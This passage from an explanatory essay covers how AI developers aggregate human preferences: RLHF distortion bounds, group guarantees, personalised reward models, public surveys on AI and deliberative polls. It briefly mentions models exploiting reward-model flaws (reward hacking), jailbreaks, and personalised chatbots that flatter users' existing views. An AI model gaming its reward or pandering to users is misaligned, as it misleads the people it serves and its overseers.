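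None of this would matter if the chatbot could answer Z, which has the highest score. But suppose the reference model almost never answers Z and splits its answers between X and Y. The penalty stops training from making Z much more likely, so the chatbot answers Y more often instead. Users then get an average utility of 0.03, when X would have given them 0.19.

The example works only because the comparison data are very different from the chatbot's own answers. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) largely answers that question, and its conclusion is much more favourable to RLHF. If the compared responses come from the reference model, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, the same order as the best possible guarantee. Otherwise, it grows roughly in proportion to β times B, where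 B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in one source and its frequency in the other.

Oko and colleagues also assume *reward clipping*, meaning the developer caps the fitted scores before training the chatbot on them. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists clipping among the existing defences against models that exploit flaws in the reward model. But the earlier analysis didn't include clipping, so the better guarantee applies to a modified version of RLHF.

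| Method | Conditions | Worst-case distortion for large β |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | One comparison per person | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning (Gölz and colleagues) | Any comparison data and any reference model | About β/2 |
| RLHF (Gölz and colleagues) | No limit on moving from the reference model | Between about β and a multiple of β² |
| RLHF (Gölz and colleagues) | Chatbot stays close to a reference model unlike the comparison data | Can grow exponentially |
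| RLHF with clipping (Oko and colleagues) | Comparison data differ from the reference model by up to B | Roughly a multiple of βB |
| RLHF with clipping (Oko and colleagues) | Comparison data come from the reference model | A multiple of β |

The two analyses are consistent, and together they give developers a fairly clear reason to collect comparisons of answers from the model they're about to train. A company that trains a small model on old comparisons of a stronger model's answers takes a bigger risk. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, which seems fair. Still, a "constant multiple" could be large enough to matter. All of these results also treat one prompt at a time, so they leave out errors a model makes when it applies what it learned from one prompt to another.

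### Guarantees for groups

The average can be good even when one group gets very little. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups, which is possible because a chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers. Its method matches the limit D(β) for every group on a list the developer writes in advance, compared with the best single mixture of answers for that group.

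Overlapping groups are difficult to handle because a user who is under 30, a parent and a coffee expert can receive only one answer at a time. Training separately for every combination of six groups could require up to 64 datasets, many of them tiny. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one mixture of answers and one weight for each group. For each new user, they blend the mixtures of that user's groups and ask for one comparison. They then adjust those groups' mixtures towards the winning answer and give more weight to the groups whose mixtures did better than the blend.

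They tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups. Each learning method saw one simulated comparison per person and had to stay fairly close to serving the coffees at random. The average distortion for whichever group did worst was:

| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 |
| Serving a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 |
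| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |

Both methods that ignored groups made people happier on average, but they left several groups worse off than random coffee would have. In a second test, a language model playing sixteen personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with groupwise learning and 1.36 with Nash learning.

Neither test involved training a language model, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at some of the data. The formal guarantee also needs far more data than the tests used. With four answers, six groups and the same limit on movement, Brodkey and colleagues' formula requires about 190,000 comparisons from a group on a single prompt to guarantee with 95% confidence that no fixed mixture beats the learned one by more than 55 to 45 within that group. The method evidently works much better in practice than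 the theorem guarantees, but a company can't cite the theorem as proof that its chatbot treats every group well.

The guarantees also depend on which groups are listed. The distortion for a group can approach 1 if its members share a favourite answer, but a group whose members want opposite things gets a guarantee no better than the one for the whole population. A group left off the list gets no guarantee of its own.

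### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also apply the maximin rule to training by focusing on the group that the model serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF does this, as does Group Robust Preference Optimization, which tells the model which group a user belongs to and minimises the largest training loss of any group. The loss measures how badly the model fits a group's comparisons. During training, the method keeps shifting weight to whichever group currently has the largest loss.

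Brodkey and colleagues object that a group's loss can be below the maximum and still be far above the lowest that the model could achieve for that group. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, no model can get its loss below about 0.69 with the usual loss function. Another group might agree on everything, so its loss could fall almost to 0. Even if that group's loss is stuck at 0.6, the method does not prioritize lowering it, because the first group's loss is higher. The method therefore focuses on the group whose members disagree most with each other, and they aren't necessarily the worst off.

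Latham and Moharrami (2026) propose maximising average welfare while setting a minimum level for each protected group. This avoids the problem, but someone has to choose the minimum, and the method has to estimate welfare from comparisons.

### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In the poem example, the blunt critique would get a wide range and the tactful one a narrow range. The developer can then see where people disagree, which an average hides, and could choose responses whose low scores aren't too bad. The researchers tried the method on real RLHF data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. It detected the conflict and helped make the chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around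 a model's safety training.

A related method learns several reward functions at once. In 2025, Halpern and three co-authors described a version that looks for a small, weighted set of functions that matches how the raters split. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, then the functions that score A higher should have 60% of the total weight. The developer doesn't have to sort the raters into groups first. For the poem, two functions would be enough, one for each ranking, with weights of 60% and 40%. The developer could then show users both kinds of critique, or find out which kind a particular user wants.

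Standard comparison data limit how much of the disagreement any method can recover. If every comparison splits 50–50, the raters may all be indifferent or may form two camps with strong, opposing views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons can't in general reveal the mix of views behind them, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Under some extra assumptions, according to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person are enough. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. Asking each rater a second, linked question would add little to the cost of training, and developers would probably learn more about disagreement that way than by recruiting twice as many raters to answer one question each.

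### A reward model for each user

Personalised reward models go furthest in adapting to individual users. Users won't rate thousands of responses to set up a chatbot, so these methods assume that people's tastes vary along a few common dimensions. The developer learns the dimensions from everyone's data, then uses a handful of choices by a new user to estimate where that user lies on each one. A user who picks a blunt critique twice might get shorter and more direct answers from then on.

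This approach depends heavily on the assumption, which will fail for people whose tastes combine in unusual ways. A few early choices can also be misleading, because people often contradict themselves when they see the same question again. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce what users already believe and narrow the information they see, and they cite calls to limit it. That limit can't be based on an individual's choices, because the people who most enjoy agreement would choose the most agreeable chatbot.

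## What do surveys say the public wants from AI?

Survey researchers ask people what AI should be for, including people who have never used a chatbot. The raters whose judgments train a reward model aren't asked this and instead judge one answer at a time. Two of the largest recent surveys come from Anthropic, and their main results look quite different from each other.

### Two studies by one company

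For the first study, the Anthropic Public Record, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, and weighted the answers to match the census. National percentages have a margin of sampling error of 0.6 points, which doesn't include errors caused by badly worded questions or by differences between people who join online panels and people who don't.

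For the second, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude. In one week in December 2025, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked a set list of questions and made up follow-ups as it went. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude also sorted the transcripts into categories. If Claude tends to misread certain answers, the error could affect both the follow-up questions and the sorting.

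| | Public Record | Claude interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | A weighted sample of Americans | Claude users who accepted an invitation |
| Question about hopes | Choose your top three from a list of 17 | If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you? |
| What the percentages count | People who put the item in their top three | People whose answer fell mainly into that category |
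| Most common hope | Curing diseases (48%) | Professional excellence (18.8%) |
| Second | Helping people with disabilities (36%) | Personal transformation (13.7%) |

Anthropic sponsored both studies and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the results aren't especially favorable to it. Only 15% of the Americans in the Public Record trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

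### Cures or careers?

These figures can't show whether the general public wants cures while Claude users want to get ahead at work, because the two studies asked different questions. Two participants posted their interviews online, as *[INT.001] Anthropic Research Study* and *what the ai*. In both, Claude first asked what they had last used a chatbot for, and then what they would choose if AI could help them "with anything in your life". Someone who badly wants a cure for Alzheimer's could easily answer the second question by asking for help with email.

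The percentages also measure different things. Each American could choose three hopes, so the shares can add up to 300%, and random choices would give each hope about 18%. Each Claude user went into one category, so those shares add up to at most 100%, and an even split among the nine categories would give each about 11%.

The order of the categories depends on how Anthropic drew them. Curing disease has no category of its own in the interviews and falls under "societal transformation" (9.4%), along with poverty, climate and inequality. Anthropic also says that about a third of the hopes were about making room for life, which matches the total for life management (13.5%), time freedom (11.1%) and financial independence (9.7%). If Anthropic had combined those three categories, the main finding would have been that Claude users want an easier life.

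The question format also affected the fears people reported. In the Public Record, 64% of the Americans surveyed were worried about job loss, while only 22% of the Claude users raised jobs and the economy. The Americans saw a list of 20 possible harms, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The Claude users had to think of the subject themselves.

Survey results also depend on who answers. About 6% of the people in the Public Record used AI every day both at work and at home. They worried less than the general public about every harm on the list and trusted every institution more, including AI companies. But they were about as likely as everyone else to want the government involved in AI (74%, against 71% of all respondents).

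The interviews have a clear advantage over a list because the interviewer can ask why. Many people began by talking about productivity. When Claude asked what being more productive would make possible, some turned out to want something else, such as more time with their families. A company that stopped at the first answer might build a tool for sending more emails, which might not give them that time.

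But someone who has just said "productivity" would find it hard to repeat that answer when asked about the hope behind it. The follow-up may have uncovered what people already wanted, or it may have prompted them to come up with something that sounded deeper. Anthropic could find out which by giving the follow-up to a random half of participants and asking everyone again a month later.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

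In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Another 9% were more excited than concerned. Yet in a 2025 Ipsos poll, Americans were almost evenly divided, 42% to 41%, over whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks.

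In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the small research newsletter Second Raven tried to explain the difference. In October 2025 it put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about when they answered. Among people who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

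This is suggestive, but people gave their reasons after they had answered, and may have chosen reasons to fit their answers. Second Raven's overall result, 50% to 20%, was also far from Ipsos's result for the same statement, so something besides the wording must have affected the results, perhaps the sample or the answer options.

Larger surveys find the same gap between personal and social effects. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew study of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% positively. For the effect on themselves, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive. In a survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 35% thought it was that risky for the average American.

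People also have different technologies in mind when they think of AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. The definition a survey supplies can change what people think of. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested several definitions, and 21% of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The two best definitions made people more likely to see AI as detecting patterns in data and less likely to focus on it as something conscious.

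A pollster should name the technology and say whether the question is about the respondent or the country. Someone can find ChatGPT useful and still expect AI to be bad for society. This may be why, in Pew's data, young Americans use chatbots the most but are also more pessimistic about AI than older Americans. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

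### Safety against speed

Almost everyone will say they want safety if they don't have to give anything up for it, so some surveys ask about tradeoffs. Vigers and Lall's Gallup report, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. In a 2025 poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% wanted them to go fast. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 most American voters chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

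These are large majorities, but the phrase "getting it right" flatters one side. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a more careful method called a conjoint experiment. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose from pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Before choosing, everyone read a summary of the benefits and risks of AI.

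Respondents again preferred safety to innovation, but by a smaller margin. Giving a proposal the aim of safety rather than innovation made it 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. About 43% of the pairs had the same aim on both sides, so they can't be used to compare the two aims. If we leave those pairs out, the 12 points correspond to respondents choosing safety over innovation by roughly 61% to 39%.

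That is well short of 80% to 9%. Part of the difference comes from which countries were surveyed. The preference for safety was strong in the United States, Britain and Germany, modest in India, and too weak in China to rule out chance. But choosing between two proposals also makes people weigh several things at once, and it can present innovation as a benefit instead of as haste. A government that expects four-fifths of the public to accept any particular slowdown is probably relying too much on the simpler question.

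The other two features, who makes the rules and whether they are national or international, mattered about a quarter as much as safety, and preferences varied by country. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred rules made by governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by technology firms. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international rules, Chinese respondents favoured national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

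The alternatives on offer also affect support for drastic measures. Just under two-thirds of American adults backed an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe, in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). That sounds like a mandate for a pause. But for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
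|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Standards beat both alternatives, so there is no Condorcet cycle, and a majority still prefers a ban to doing nothing. Someone who ranks standards first, a ban second and nothing last will support a pause if the only other choice seems to be nothing. In the same survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the AI Policy Institute offered standards as an alternative. Both organisations are advocacy groups, and independent pollsters should repeat these questions. But the second group's results make a ban look less popular than the first group's, which is some reassurance that neither simply found what any campaigner would want.

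### Regulation by a government people distrust

In the Public Record, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. So at least 51% wanted government involvement without saying they trusted the federal government to make those decisions.

Other surveys also show support for more AI regulation alongside low confidence in the government to do it well. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

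People who distrust the government may still want it to regulate AI, particularly if the alternative is to let AI companies regulate themselves. The companies were trusted even less than the government, while independent experts were trusted most, at 43%. When Anthropic asked what would make AI benefit humanity, the most popular measure was holding AI companies legally liable for harm, which 47% put in their top three. Liability depends on laws and courts, but it doesn't require officials to approve each model.

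Confidence in government also depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats who lacked it rose by 20 points to 74%. Some people probably distrust the current administration rather than regulation itself.

However, The Public Record asked about "development and regulation" in a single question, and a person may want officials to inspect AI without wanting them to build it. Those who said yes may therefore not all have been agreeing to the same thing.

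Surveys disagree about how age affects attitudes to AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were concerned about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over, whereas Pew found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. The two surveys asked different questions of different populations, so both may be right. We won't know which generation is more worried until someone asks the same people both questions.

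### Answers without opinions

All of this assumes that people have opinions to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of repeated interviews with the same Americans between 1956 and 1960. On some issues, a person's answer in one interview did little to predict their answer in the next. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on those issues and were answering more or less at random. These were the original "non-attitudes," the label Ghafouri and colleagues gave to some of the chatbot ratings. These researchers explain that people may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Around 1980, another group asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

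The political scientist Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability in people who do have opinions. Someone who mildly favours regulation may find "too strict" a reasonable answer one day and "about right" another. AI pollsters could give people more information before asking them, as Converse's view suggests, and write better questions, as Achen's suggests.

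Survey answers about particular laws are the most doubtful. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model of survey answers to estimate that people with no interest in AI had a 93% chance of being unaware of the European Union's AI rules. Even for people who were very interested, the chance was 60%. The paper also estimated a 73% chance that someone who called current regulation "too strict" would support legal requirements for AI. Such a person may want lighter rules, which is consistent, or may not have known how strict the current rules were.

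Random answers matter less when the result is lopsided. In the Gallup question about safety and speed, only 9% chose speed. If people with no opinion split evenly between the two options, at most about 18% could have been guessing, and a large majority would still favor safety without them. A 61–39 split is much weaker evidence, because it could come from 78% of people guessing and 22% always choosing safety. But Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who thought AI riskier preferred safety more strongly, and pure guessing wouldn't produce that pattern.

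Guessers don't always split evenly. People with no opinion may lean towards "safety" because it is an attractive word. Pollsters can reduce the problem by letting people say they aren't sure, as Pew did when it asked about the pace of AI: 16% weren't sure, while 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Asking the same people again would help more, because a national figure can barely move from year to year even when many people change their answers in opposite directions.

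### From a percentage to a rule

Surveys are good at finding priorities that most people share and things that most people want banned. In a University of Maryland survey, people assessed arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before giving their view. The treaty had 74% support, with Republicans and Democrats only two points apart. Support was down from 81% in 2024, so even a popular ban can lose support. A government could still act on a result like this without worrying much about the exact wording.

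It's much harder to learn from a survey how much weight people give each goal. When 80% of people accept slower development for the sake of safety, we don't learn how long a delay they would accept. They might accept six months but refuse ten years, especially if the delay held up the medical cures that many of them hope for. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), most Americans wanted a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had been proven more accurate. A hospital would still need to know whether the human may overrule the AI, and how many missed tumours patients would accept in exchange for human involvement.

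Broad hopes can also conflict with the steps needed to achieve them. For its *UK AI Compass Report*, Diffusion asked 2,774 British adults to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six policies. People mostly chose safety, but the two sides were only seven points apart on whether the National Health Service should share patient data with technology companies to improve services. Many people who would rank curing disease first might refuse to share the records that researchers want to use.

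A conjoint experiment could estimate some of the missing weights if it varied the amount of each feature. Researchers could offer rules that delay new medicines by one, three or five years and cut the risk of a serious accident by different amounts, then look for the point at which people switch. That would show roughly how much delay people accept for a given reduction in risk, but it would cover only that trade-off and reflect perhaps a minute's thought.

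Even this would not tell a company how its chatbot should respond in most cases. Among the Claude users, 11.7% worried that AI was too restricted and 10.8% that it was too permissive or agreeable. The first group might be thinking of a chatbot that won't help a novelist write a murder scene, and the second of one that agrees with a man who says his whole family is against him. The company could satisfy both groups in these two cases, but it would have to ask them about each case to find out.

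## Does discussion make a group's views more consistent?

People usually answer survey questions without talking to anyone who disagrees with them. Deliberation, or discussion in which people weigh the reasons for and against each option, could give them better-informed opinions. It might also solve part of the aggregation problem. Some political theorists think a group that has discussed a question is less likely to end up in a Condorcet cycle like the one Ann, Ben and Cara had over lock-picking.

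Large groups don't end up agreeing by reasoning together, so their differing preferences still have to be aggregated. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion has a weaker effect. They argue that it can produce *meta-agreement*, in which people agree on what a question is about while still disagreeing about the answer.

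Their example is a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power. People first come to see it as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn where each option lies on that line. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and gas is in between. One person may rank wind first and coal last, and another may do the reverse, but both rankings are single-peaked on the same line. As long as everyone's ranking is single-peaked on that line, there can't be a cycle.

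Greater consistency isn't always an improvement. If discussion persuades Cara that the chatbot question is really about caution, she may move full answers to the bottom of her ranking, which ends the cycle. But her reasonable objection to warnings then counts for little. Whoever persuades a group that a question is about caution also has a lot of influence over the answer.

### Nine deliberative polls

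List and colleagues used data from deliberative polls, a method developed by one of them, James Fishkin. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, invite its members to a weekend of discussion, and send them briefing materials with arguments for and against each option. Participants talk in small, randomly assigned groups, with moderators who try to let everyone speak without steering the group towards any option or towards consensus. The groups also question panels of experts who disagree with each other. At the end, participants answer the same questions as in the first interview.

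To measure how close a group is to being single-peaked, List and colleagues look for the line of options that fits the most people:

- S = m/n, where n is the number of people and m is the number whose rankings are single-peaked on the best-fitting line

In simulations, a higher S made cycles less likely. S can't fall to 0, because with k options, any given line fits 2^(k−1) of the k! possible rankings without ties. The best line must therefore fit at least 2^(k−1)/k! of the people, which is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. Ann, Ben and Cara have the lowest possible S for three options, because the line of caution fits two of the three.

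The nine polls covered thirteen issues and had between 132 and 343 participants each. S rose by 0.10 on average, but the gain depended on how much attention the issue had already received.

| Issues | Average S before | Average S after |
|---|---|---|
| Little attention (six polls on Texas electricity policies, one on sharing tax revenue around New Haven) | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Some attention (three polls on goals for Texas electricity) | 0.31 | 0.42 |
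| A lot of attention (Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the issues in the last row had only three options and the others had four or five. But the pattern remains after adjusting for the different minimums. People had presumably argued about the monarchy for years, so a weekend of discussion added little.

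Single-peakedness rose by an average of 0.15 among participants who knew the most at the end, and by 0.05 among the others. This suggests that learning contributed to the rise, and that people weren't only copying politicians' positions. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. Preferences about tax revenue became more single-peaked mostly while people were discussing that subject, so the briefing materials alone probably didn't cause the change.

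Agreement on the answer didn't generally increase. Before the poll for SWEPCO, a Texas electricity company, 69% of the people who named a first choice wanted new wind or solar power. Afterwards, 51% wanted conservation and 29% wanted wind or solar. The group was more divided, yet S rose from 0.41 to 0.56.

Some of that rise may only reflect more people having a first choice, because S counts everyone in the sample. Only 149 of the 232 people named a single first choice before the SWEPCO poll, compared with 224 afterwards. If nobody without a first choice counted as single-peaked, the single-peaked share among those who had one fell from about 63% to 58%. The same check removes the gain on four of the ten less-debated issues but not on the other six. Discussion evidently helps people form an opinion. There is also evidence that it arranges those opinions along a common line, but it is weaker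 than the average suggests.

On all thirteen issues, some option beat or tied with every other in head-to-head majority votes both before and after discussion, so there were no cycles for discussion to remove. That option changed on eight of the thirteen issues. In Australia, before the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the participants' choice moved from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament. People who had given the first interview but hadn't taken part still favoured direct election when interviewed again. A company should expect different answers from a deliberative poll than from an ordinary survey, but avoiding cycles is a poor reason to pay for a deliberative poll.

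### Groups that become more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned that discussion can push people to extremes. When most members of a group lean the same way, they hear mostly arguments for that side and want each other's approval, so they tend to finish with a stronger version of the view they started with. Sunstein calls this group polarisation. In 2005, he and two colleagues had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, with separate groups for each city. The Boulder groups became more liberal, and most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative.

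Single-peaked preferences don't prevent this. A whole group can move to one end of the line and still have consistent majority preferences.

Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, argues that structured deliberation can reduce polarisation. He and Sunstein may both be right, since the Colorado groups were deliberately made up of like-minded people, whereas a deliberative poll mixes people from a random sample and gives them opposing arguments. Sunstein himself contrasted deliberative polls with the groups that worried him. But a company that recruited only its own enthusiastic users would lose much of this protection against polarisation, even with good briefing materials.

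### Deliberative polls about AI

Fishkin's lab has run several deliberative polls on AI with Meta and other technology companies. Two reports titled *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, one by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) and one by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025), cover the first two polls in this table.

| Date | Subject | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chatbots | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
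| October 2024 | AI agents | Nearly 900 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| November 2025 | AI agents | 503 | India, United States |
| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | About 550 | India, United States |

The first two polls had control groups of 1,108 and 1,033 people, who answered the questions without joining the discussions. Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in the 2025 poll on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if they could approve an action before the agent completed it. A survey that asked only whether AI should handle people's money would have missed that condition. Participants also wanted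 agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives detailed figures for the 319 Americans who discussed AI glasses. They rated each proposal before and after the event, with higher numbers meaning stronger support.

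| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I control when the glasses process my surroundings, and they capture only what I tell them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 7.95 | 8.59 |
| The glasses are always processing and decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 3.12 | 2.35 |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use the glasses there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 6.53 | 7.83 |
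| There are no rules for using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 4.24 | 3.20 |
| Governments decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 4.05 | 4.25 |

The percentages can be misleading, because about a tenth of participants had no opinion beforehand and very few had none afterwards. Support for government control rose by seven points, but the average rating barely changed, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Support for the glasses that decide when to record hardly changed, while opposition rose from 55% to 73%. Most of the new opponents had apparently been undecided.

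Discussion didn't make all of these views consistent. Afterwards, 65% opposed having no rules in public, but no rule-maker had majority support. Governments got 39%, companies 24% and the AI assistant on the glasses 20%. 68% thought people should decide for themselves, guided by social norms, so at least 32% both supported individual choice and opposed having no rules. They may have wanted a few basic rules, such as consent before recording, and freedom otherwise. These figures could support an argument by Meta for better user settings or by a legislator for a law.

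Opinion also varied by country. Indian participants slightly preferred that governments decide how people use wearables in public, according to Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

### Who writes the briefing?

A deliberative poll gives its organisers more chances to influence people than a survey does. Meta sells AI glasses, and participants in these polls tended to leave with a better opinion of AI. In each of ten country samples between 2023 and 2025, the share who said AI had a positive effect on their lives rose, by between 1 point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. The briefing may have been too favourable to AI, or people may like a technology more once they understand it. Participants did learn something, as the share of Americans who could define an AI "hallucination" rose from 38% to 55% at the 2025 poll on glasses, but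 the share who knew what data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%.

Whatever caused the shift during discussion, the public mood changed more between 2023 and 2025. Among Americans, the positive share rose from 38% to 47% during the 2025 event, but it had been 50% before discussion in 2023.

As a precaution, Stanford had outside academics and non-profit organisations check the briefing materials for the 2025 poll on AI agents, and an advisory committee check those for the poll on glasses. The results weren't all convenient for Meta, since participants firmly rejected glasses that record without being told to. But participants can only rate the proposals that organisers give them, and none of the proposals about glasses was to keep them out of public places altogether.

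A control group can show that an event changed people's minds, but not whether good arguments or a slanted briefing changed them. Organisers could test this by giving half of the small groups a briefing written by the company's critics. For the poll on glasses, the only comparison with the control group that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published is from before the event, so even the event's overall effect is less certain than it could be.

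Moderators can be biased too, and some people talk more than others. At the poll on glasses, software managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet people to contribute and stepped in when someone was rude. More than 90% of the Americans agreed that it gave everyone the chance to take part, but 20% said it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, which is a lot for a moderator that is supposed to be neutral. Software also can't stop a fluent speaker from being more persuasive than a hesitant one.

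The people who attend may also be unusual. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports 1,068 responses to the first survey in a national deliberation on AI and 271 to the one after the deliberation. In the poll about glasses, the American participants closely matched the control group in age, gender, education and where they lived, but willingness to spend hours discussing AI is harder to match.

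Opinions formed over a weekend could also fade. In 2019 Fishkin's team gathered more than 500 American voters to discuss national issues, and a year later the participants' voting still differed from that of a control group. Views about AI glasses may not last as long, because few people will face anything like an election that reminds them of what they decided. A company could ask the same participants again after six months, before it uses their answers to design a product.

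### How the Habermas Machine works

Deliberation is slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys after patients, doctors and others had argued over the trade-offs. The new rules weighed ten factors and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. They also cite Fishkin's "trilemma", the idea that political equality, mass participation and serious discussion are hard to achieve together. A vote gives everyone an equal say but involves no discussion, while a deliberative poll includes discussion but only among a few hundred people.

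Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to speed things up with a system they named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of rational public discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this Habermas Machine on groups of about five people, who never speak to each other. For each question, the procedure takes about 15 minutes:

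1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32, that try to express common ground.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the drafts to show the group.
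5. The participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, runs another simulated election, and has the group rank the results.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares chains of majorities. A chain is only as strong as its narrowest majority, and one option ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back. In the earlier example of 23 voters, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A. The chain from B through C to A has a strength of 13, while A's direct win over B has a strength of 12, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, with chain strengths of 13 and 12, so B wins.

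This method returns a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. It also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, whereas in standard RLHF, adding a few copies of an answer can change which answer wins. The Habermas Machine handles cycles with a voting rule rather than relying on discussion to prevent them. A yes-or-no question about the voting age couldn't produce a cycle anyway. The system is designed to produce agreement on the answer, which List and colleagues thought unnecessary.

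### Did it help people agree?

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member was trained to act as mediator and promised a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants also endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

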